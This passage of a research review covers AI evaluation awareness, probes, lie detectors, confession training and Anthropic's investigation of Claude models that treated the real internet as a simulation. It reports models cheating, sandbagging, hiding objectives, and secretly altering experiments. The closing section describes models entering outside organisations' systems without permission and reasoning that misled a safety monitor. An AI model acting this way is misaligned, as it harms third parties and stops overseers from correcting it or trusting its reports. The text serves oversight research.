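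A model that mentions being tested may not believe it is. Souly and colleagues counted hypothetical or uncertain remarks, as well as suspicions that someone was trying to manipulate the model. The models often went on to do the task and later reasoned confidently as if it were real. A model could also suspect a test without saying so where researchers can see it. GPT-5 never mentioned tests, but the institute could not see its reasoning, and GPT-5 writes little while using tools.

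The institute later found that a model's ability to identify tests can rise while its tendency to mention them unasked falls. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of tests that the model identified when asked after the interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The unasked mentions alone would suggest that the newer model was less aware of tests. The results from asking don't include a false-alarm rate, so part of the rise could come from a greater readiness to call anything a test.

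Models can also suspect a test when there is none. Donnelly and colleagues had an AI judge search the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, for suspicions that a request was intended as a test. The judge found them in 14.0% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, and in 9.5% of responses to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. These suspicions were only about 1.5 times as likely on HarmBench as on WildChat, so an unprompted remark of this kind is weak evidence of a test.

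Remarks that a question looked like an exam question were more informative. They appeared in 34.5% of responses to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and in 7.5% of responses to WildChat, a set of people's conversations with a chatbot. That makes them 4.6 times as common in MMLU responses. Some of the apparent false alarms in WildChat may have been correct, because users sometimes tried to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules, which is a kind of test.

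### What a probe for evaluation awareness detects

Reading a model's activations avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another open-weight model. For one probe, they wrote questions such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated, paired each with the answers "yes" and "no", and averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers. They then measured how closely the activations on new text matched this difference.

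The probe separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the set. But it tended to misclassify real users' mathematics questions, which resemble benchmark questions.

This last error suggests that a probe may respond to a text's format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this by varying format and purpose separately. She first trained a probe on the usual data, benchmark questions and ordinary chatbot requests, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She then had another AI rewrite real requests in the format of benchmark questions, and trained a second probe on examples of both purposes in both formats. The table gives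 the share of each kind of text that each probe classified as a test.

| Text | Usual training | Training on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was detecting the format. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on this probe. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the purpose of the text. However, the second probe was tested on new examples from the same collections it had learned from, and all the conversational test material came from a single set of dialogues, so it may have learned to recognise those collections instead.

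In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with the models' self-reports in six open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, probes on at least one layer separated WildChat conversations from MASK, an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7. In some other layers, the AUROC fell below 0.5.

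The models rarely said that they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK from each model and had an AI judge look for signs of evaluation awareness. The judge found none in 93.9% to 99.8% of responses, depending on the model, and most of the signs it did find were weak or ambiguous. At most 0.2% of any model's responses clearly stated that it was being tested or showed strategic adaptation.

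The researchers also checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were the ones that led to remarks about tests. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. This is evidence of a gap between what the models represent and what they say, but a correlation would have been hard to detect in this data. All the prompts came from the same test, so they may have differed little in how test-like they were, and the judge gave almost every response the same score.

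Heidari and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models as the models generated text. In three of them, this clearly increased remarks about evaluation, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction evidently relates to evaluation, but injecting "dust" also makes a model more likely to write about dust, so the result doesn't show that the models were using this direction before the researchers strengthened it.

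Nguyen and colleagues found a sharper difference between reading a direction with a probe and using it to change behaviour. They instructed Llama to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while pushing the activations along the probes' directions recovered less than 5%. The model's behaviour depended on whether it represented its situation as a test, but the probes had not found a representation that controlled that behaviour.

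Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether a probe can tell that a model has recognised a *particular* test. Checking this requires knowing what the model recognised, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believed it was being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

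When told that it belonged to this family, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its MMLU answers, 14.8% of its WildChat answers and 5.0% of its HarmBench answers. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every set of prompts in that comparison, including MMLU. So the model had linked the symbol to the idea of a test, but without such a statement it relied mostly on whether the prompt looked like an exam question.

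Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66. A probe built like the one Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.49, no better than guessing. A tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely scored 0.72, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.63.

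Some probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on one set of prompts, but every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so the probes may have been detecting the first word. The overall result also comes from one unusual model. The researchers had built all their tools on the original Qwen, and this model's extra training may have changed how it represents tests.

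A probe can therefore establish that a model's activations contain information that separates one collection of texts from another. Careful controls can rule out explanations such as differences in length or format. A probe can't show by itself that the model has concluded it is being tested, or that it would say so. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because the silent model marked tests that the probes missed.

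### What developers report

Developers describe evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models' properties and risks. These cards mix three kinds of figures, which the table below separates. The last column gives the share of transcripts in which tools for reading activations found signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

| Model | Mentions a test unasked | Identifies a test when asked | Internal signs |
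|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1% of turns | – | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | – | 43% |

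The first four rows are the UK AI Security Institute's results. The first two come from one set of tests and the next two from another, so rows are comparable only within each pair.

The figures for Mythos Preview come from *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of its system card. The digest also gives results by turn. In 6.5% of turns, the activations suggested awareness of a test but the text didn't. In 0.8%, the text mentioned a test but the tools found no sign of awareness in the activations, and in 0.3%, both showed signs of awareness. So the text showed no awareness in about 96% of the turns with a clear internal sign. But the tools also found nothing in almost three quarters of the turns in which the text mentioned a test, so they probably miss many cases where the model doesn't mention one too.

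For the four newest models in the table, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which uses a stricter scale. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The percentages are the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which requires a link between the model's suspicion that it is being tested and a concrete choice it makes. The figures therefore depend on the judge's interpretation of what influenced the model. They are not self-reports, and they don't show what Mythos 5.2 would answer if asked whether it was being tested.

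Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that stated evaluation awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of tests and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized". According to Heidari and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also describe evaluation awareness. They add that one outside tester declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

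cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic had tried to measure this for Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representations of evaluation. A passage from that model's system card, which the review *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes, reports modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer of an application. Anthropic could not tell whether the model behaved better because it expected to be watched or because suspecting a test was part of how it recognised misuse.

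A small outside experiment, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a task that tempted it to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative. They suggest that Fable 5.2 had not already treated every run as a test, because if it had, the added line would have given it no new information. Fable 5.1 may have ignored the line, or it may have already known it was being tested and cheated anyway.

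### Self-knowledge or an eye for artificial text

A model that correctly says it is being tested could be drawing on knowledge of its own situation, or it could simply be recognizing that the text looks artificial, which an outside judge could do equally well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats it as a central concern for the field that models may merely be responding to the quirks of benchmarks.

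Humans can do the task at least as well as the models that Needham and colleagues tested. Devbunova cites a human upper bound of about 0.92 from that study, compared with 0.83 for the best model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the study also found a strong correlation between human and model judgments of how authentic scenarios seemed. The clues, all visible in the transcript, included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal users.

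Souly and colleagues came closer to removing such clues. They summarised tasks from their coworkers' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and rebuilt them in a simulation that copied Claude Code's tools and instructions. Three Claude models then had to pick out the simulation from a pair of sessions, one real and one simulated. Two did worse than chance, and the early version of Opus 4.5 was right only 62% of the time. If the models had some other way of sensing a simulation, it should have helped here.

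It is hard to see how a model could have a special sense of being tested, because, as with pasted reasoning, a test and a real conversation with exactly the same text would produce the same activations. Any special advantage in recognizing tests would have to come from training, such as familiarity with a published benchmark or with the kinds of work people usually give the model.

Some evidence suggests that models use this kind of background knowledge. The same Claude models easily distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, even in the improved simulation, and their explanations often mentioned that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because a model that knows where companies currently use it has good reason to doubt that it is running important safety research. That would be knowledge about the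 model's own situation, but an outside judge with the same facts could reach the same conclusion. A single sentence about its situation also changed how often the silent version of Qwen used the symbol, which shows that a model can connect the idea of a test to itself.

To separate the two readings directly, researchers could compare a model's answers about its own unfinished task with those of equally capable models given the same transcript and the same facts about where the first model is in use. EvalDetectBench's results are only a rough substitute. Models judging real sessions gave almost the same average score to sessions from their own developer's models (0.498) as to those from other developers' models (0.521). A model that recognised its own real work should have rated it as clearly more real. But these scores cover only real sessions, so they don't show whether a model is better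 at spotting tests of itself.

An outside judge that detects tests as accurately as a model can't always replace the model's own answer. Testers already know whether they are running a test, so they ask in order to learn what the model believes, which may change its behaviour. Capable judges can disagree about the same text. In one transcript from EvalDetectBench, a request for a business spreadsheet mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work also involves review and called the request practical. GPT-5.4's verdict would therefore be poor evidence of what Opus believed.

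False alarms matter most to someone who doesn't know whether a situation is real. When Souly and colleagues asked Claude models follow-up questions after ordinary programming work, the models called real sessions tests about as often as they did simulated ones. The likelihood ratio of "this is a test" was therefore close to 1, so the answer gave almost no evidence about whether the session was real. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models similarly mistook the real internet for a simulation, and acting on that mistake could harm other people.

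## Experiments with models trained to hide or to disclose what they know

Most of the experiments so far gave the model no reason to hide what it noticed. But a model might gain from seeming unaware of a test or of tampering, for example because its overseers would then inspect it less closely. Such a model gives the same answer whether or not it has noticed anything, so the overseers can't learn from its answer whether it has.

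The invented model reports tampering in 60% of tampered cases and 10% of clean ones, and tampering occurs in 5% of cases. If the model starts to answer in tampered cases just as it does in clean ones, its hit rate falls to 10%, the same as its false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1. Out of 1,000 cases, it now answers "yes" in 5 of the 50 tampered ones and 95 of the 950 clean ones. Only 5 of the 100 alarms are correct, so the probability of tampering stays at 5% after either a "yes" or a "no".

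An overseer usually won't know whether a model is hiding something. If 20% of models did so, and tampering were equally common among all models, the average hit rate would be 50%, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and a "yes" would still raise the probability of tampering to about 21%. But if models do the tampering themselves, as in the SmartVault, the tampered cases may come mainly from models that hide what they know. If all of them did, the ratio would be 1, however honest the other models were. Tests with planted tampering might not reveal this problem, because a model that suspects a test could report the planted tampering and stay silent about the rest.

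Some evidence from ordinary work fits this argument. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 44 model versions on tasks whose instructions conflicted with the tests used to check the work. By its corrected estimates, agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of their final reports when they had not cheated and 51% when they had. Some agents that left it out may not have noticed the conflict or may have thought it unimportant, so the difference does not prove concealment.

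### Lies and other false denials

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as asserting something you believe to be false, so a model's false denial is a lie only if the model believes it is false. To test for lying, researchers need to know what the model believes as well as what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two, and it found that leading models were quite prone to lie under pressure. Researchers can ask a neutral question to learn what a model believes, then ask again while it plays a role, such as a company's spokesperson, and check whether the two answers contradict each other.

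Even a contradiction may have another explanation. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suggest that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model playing the spokesperson may believe the company's story while it plays the part. This resembles self-deception. A model that had convinced itself its camera feed was genuine would sincerely deny any tampering.

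A model may also lack information about why it gave an answer. In one test, models chose a wrong answer because it had a star next to it, then justified the choice from the content of the question. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason without hiding the real one.

Training can also make a model deny something by reflex. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) raises the concern that training a model to deny having preferences could make it less honest about its other internal states. If so, it might also deny noticing an edit to its earlier words. The argument rests largely on an analogy with experiments in which training a model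 to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

Finally, a model may act like a human simulator and say what it expects the listener to believe, as chat models do when they agree with a user's mistaken opinion. If the owner seems sure that the diamond is safe, the model might say it is for that reason alone.

These denials can look identical in a transcript, but they need different remedies. Rewarding honesty could discourage a lie, but it can't give a model access to a fact it doesn't represent. A reflexive denial might disappear if the overseer asks differently.

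### Recovering secrets that researchers planted

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They then measured how often an auditor could work out the fact, including when the model refused to answer direct questions.

| Secret | Where the model got it | How the model used it | Best results on direct questions |
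|---|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Inferred from training examples that never stated it | Gave advice suited to that gender | Over 90% |
| An encoded instruction | Read it in the prompt | Followed it along with the user's request | Over 90% |
| A single word | Inferred from training examples that never stated it | Gave hints in a guessing game | Little improvement |

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt. So the models could use the information even though they gave false answers about it.

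The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time, so a success rate above 90% is a large improvement over chance.

The most effective techniques had the model continue a text that someone else had begun, instead of answering questions as an assistant. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. A model may not need to recall the secret to refuse a direct question, so these tools may find little at that moment. The single word was harder to recover because training had strongly suppressed it, although combinations of techniques did better.

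An auditor looking for tampering would face a harder task, because it wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Pressing a model for a secret could also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training in concealment and cheating on tests. It confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the set, although nobody had trained it to do these things. If a method with that false-alarm rate caught 90% of real secrets, a confession would be only about 3 to 5 times as likely from a model with a secret as from one without. If the auditor initially put the probability of a secret at 5%, a confession would raise it to between 15% and 22%.

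### Training models to confess

Developers can reward a model for volunteering secrets instead of extracting them from an unwilling one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

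*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that deceives the grader might not also deceive the confession judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then gets more reward on average. But even if a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time, confessing gets more reward than denying if the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, which is likely if the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

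OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on kinds of misbehaviour outside its training. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess must be higher. If it had broken its instructions in half of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of the violations.

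In another experiment, OpenAI used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task required sentences of particular lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing a false word count after each sentence. Although the same judge scored the confessions, they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. The judge had trouble noticing a wrong count but could easily confirm one that the model had pointed out.

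Almost all the missed confessions came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues also found an apparent decline on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The test's prompt included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't clearly say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the motive might be what an overseer most needs to know.

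These tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, which doesn't necessarily give a model a reason to lie about it afterwards. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more thorough confessions rather than greater honesty. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer all its overseers' questions honestly and still leave out a problem they hadn't thought to ask about.

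**Admitting hidden objectives.** In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) put more pressure on the model to lie. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, but it always replied honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true. They trained it to make the mistakes as well as admit them, so that it would learn to admit its own errors.

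They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its prompt, such as obtaining a student's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the objective secret. When asked directly, the model always denied having a hidden objective before the training and almost always admitted it afterwards. The F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of "yes" answers that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. With equal numbers of cases with and without a hidden objective, this corresponds to a hit rate of about 96%. The false-alarm rate was at most 1%, so the likelihood ratio was roughly 100 or more.

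Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the model's hidden objective, depending on the task. In one of the four tasks, the model revealed fewer details when it was given an innocent cover story. Open-ended questions produced more denials than questions with fixed options, and questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked least well. Li, Phuong and Tan suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful. The fine-tuning did not stop the model from pursuing the objective.

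Secret objectives are very different from errors about school subjects, but the model only had to repeat an objective written in its prompt. A model that had inferred tampering from subtle clues would have no such text to repeat.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for getting models to report behaviour they learned in training. The method uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The researchers made many versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one adapter to make every version describe its own. They could then attach the adapter to a new model.

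Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried this adapter method on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours. One version switched to French when a rare marker appeared, and another slipped poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where the adapter failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have.

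Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model. They average the model's activations on up to 500 prompts from its training data and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. The difference should represent what the model learned from that data. They then train the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training signal keeps the model writing ordinary English, so that it reports in English that it sometimes uses French, rather than switching to French.

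This produced correct reports for all seven behaviours and about half as many invented ones. But the method requires the data that taught the model the behaviour, and nobody would have an equivalent dataset for a secret edit or a faked camera feed. The example answers used in training also begin by agreeing that something is unusual, which could encourage false alarms.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest reviewer in an adapter that stays off while the main model works. Training the reviewer therefore can't change the main model's behavior, so developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, the method reached 96% detection on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had given a hidden objective.

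### Whether admissions extend to facts nobody can check

When a model learns to admit checkable faults, researchers can test how far this extends to new kinds of checkable facts, and the results are mixed. They can't directly measure whether the model will also admit facts nobody can check.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that honesty training transferred to some extent to new subjects in models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning them to be honest about unrelated subjects was one of the most reliable ways to get truthful answers to 90 test questions, but no technique removed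 all the false answers.

Hopkins and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. Training on half of the types of lie raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but AUROC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the original model. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. The models seem to have learned to recognize particular types of lie, not to report lying in general.

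Models were also better at judging whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than whether they themselves had. This is evidence against the idea that they were using private knowledge of their own lies. It also suggests that an overseer may learn more by asking a model to judge the transcript as an outsider than by asking it whether it lied.

Even when training improves unrelated answers, the improvement may have little to do with truth. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on either true or false answers about an author's gender, then gave them unrelated honesty tests. The training changed the results in the same way whether the answers had been true or false. This equally weakens the fear that one trained falsehood will make a model generally dishonest and the hope that a few honest answers will make it generally honest. Studies of honesty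 training therefore need a comparison model trained on false answers.

The reasoning behind confessions suggests that transfer is most likely for facts that are hard for a judge to find but easy to confirm, such as a wrong word count, or an edited message that the overseer can compare with a log. A model that points to such a fact supplies the evidence that earns its reward. But suppose the model has found an unfamiliar attack on a camera. If the judge would accept "nothing to report" 99% of the time and a true account of the attack 80% of the time, the model would earn more by staying silent. Training could produce a model that admits exactly what its judge can confirm, as the impossibility theorem allows, and this model would do well in every experiment described here.

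A habit of admitting faults can also weaken in later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that often reported its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They trained it 20 separate times by the same procedure, which rewarded only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding, and the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%.

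These models had to volunteer their failures, and a direct question might have produced steadier results. But they did not always admit failures they knew about. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent and consistent, and adding a message that the answer was wrong did not improve them further. Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour after a failed attempt. Without such a safeguard, a developer can't assume that a new version of a model will admit as much as the last one did. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a related problem, in which rewarding correct results teaches small models to make claims they can't support, and offers a way to check for this risk before training.

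### Models made deceptive on purpose

Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made deceptive. A 2025 Anthropic comparison of ways to detect lies and encourage honesty, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises, used 32 such models. They are useful because researchers know what each one is hiding, but they may differ from a model that became deceptive during ordinary training.

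The censored Chinese models provide some evidence that the results carry over. Taking the models out of their assistant role worked well, as it had on two of the three planted secrets. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to classify their own answers, the models recognised false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. However, developers deliberately trained these models to censor, so they are only a partial substitute for a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

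Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues trained each secret into a model in a single round of fine-tuning. In an earlier version of their study, they did not mix enough unrelated conversation into the training data for two model families. This biased those models' activations towards the secret and made the tools for reading them look unrealistically effective. A secret that emerged over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the network. On the other hand, the researchers trained their models to resist direct questions, and a model that became deceptive by accident might not have had that training.

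Cooney and colleagues question whether models built to lie are lying at all. They surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new models that discussed their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers. Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on models that lied because of a prompt, but only 50% to 65% on the 13 models that had learned to lie in training. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 82% on these 13 models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm the models' beliefs.

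To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show what it really believes. They can therefore test lie detectors only on models whose beliefs they have already exposed, and not on a model that hides its beliefs completely.

Examples from ordinary training are also hard to interpret. *Why did my model do that?* argues that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 underperformed on a test almost entirely because they were confused about what the user wanted. A critic replied that more detailed experiments on o3 had shown that it responded to the consequences of its score. If a model was confused, it had no plan to reveal when asked about its motive.

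Researchers at Anthropic describe a clearer case of concealment, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was running in an AI lab setting. The model secretly altered the experiment so that it would not test what it was meant to, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly to vouch for its work. Anyone who inspected the files could have found the change, so the model may have had little to gain from denying it.

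## Anthropic's investigation of models that called the real internet a simulation

Several Claude models called the real internet a simulation while they were breaking into real systems, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to establish whether they had believed it. In most of the experiments so far, researchers had designed the situation and knew the right answer before they questioned the model, but Anthropic had to investigate afterwards without knowing the answer. It questioned the models at many points in the recorded runs, and their answers depended on when and how it asked and on who the model thought would read the reply.

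### An explanation and its correction

All the incidents happened in security exercises that ask a model to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. They found real systems that belonged to outside organisations and entered them without permission. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September, which together involved four models and seven runs. (A separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August is not among them.)

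In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic explained the behaviour as a factual mistake. It wrote that the setup had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Designers of security exercises often add realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove to a model that it has left the exercise.

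But the July report also contained evidence that fits this explanation less well. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks correctly gave the year as 2026.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. Anthropic published its full correction on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had shown *biased reasoning*, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. It also thought they had been reckless, because they kept trying to complete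 the task even when this could cause harm.

The July explanation came from reading the chain of thought. For the September report, Anthropic also asked follow-up questions, reran parts of the runs with altered evidence, and examined the models' activations. It did this for the three July incidents and looked at the fourth only briefly. Language models did much of the scoring, and people could not check every verdict, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

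### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

The Mythos 5 run worries Anthropic most. The model planned to publish a harmful package on a public software registry, which would have been acceptable only if the registry was fake.

Anthropic investigated mainly by reading what the model did and the reasons it gave. No person took part while the model worked, so its remarks about a simulation were unprompted. These remarks are direct evidence of how it justified each step, but not necessarily of everything it considered or of what determined its actions.

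Mythos 5 usually wrote as though everything around it was simulated. After finding several real internet domains, it concluded that the simulation must be "very elaborate". When real security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could recognise such evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated three of them (about 1%) that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

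Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the run stopped it from doing so. The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, though, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could skip. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect simulated outputs.

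Anthropic also doesn't report how the copies judged outputs from a convincing simulation, so the 79% has no false-alarm rate to compare it with. If the copies would have called 60% of those outputs real, a verdict of "real" would be only about 1.3 times as likely on the real internet as in the simulation, although many such verdicts could still add up to strong evidence.

Anthropic also gave different models the recorded run with its full context, which avoids some of these problems. It stopped the run just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and asked whether the systems were real. The newer Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time, while Mythos 5 was among the models least likely to do so. When asked just after that step whether the reasoning had been biased, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it had about 23% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Mythos 5.1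 and Claude Opus 5.

The transcript therefore contained enough information for a better answer, and an overseer would have learned more from an outside judge than from the model itself. Anthropic cautions that a model may be less forthright about its own actions than about another model's.

The model's written reasoning also misled a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the messages, actions and results.

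### Asking the model during the run

Anthropic inserted follow-up questions into the recorded runs to estimate how the model would have answered an overseer who interrupted it at each point. The wording mattered here too, as the model often responded differently to a general question such as "What's going on?" than to a pointed one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?"

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The run lasted about 1,880 actions and included two *compactions*, in which software shortens the text a model is working from, typically by replacing older parts with a summary. The figures in the table are approximate.

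| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the plan, near action 70 | 88% |
| Until action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
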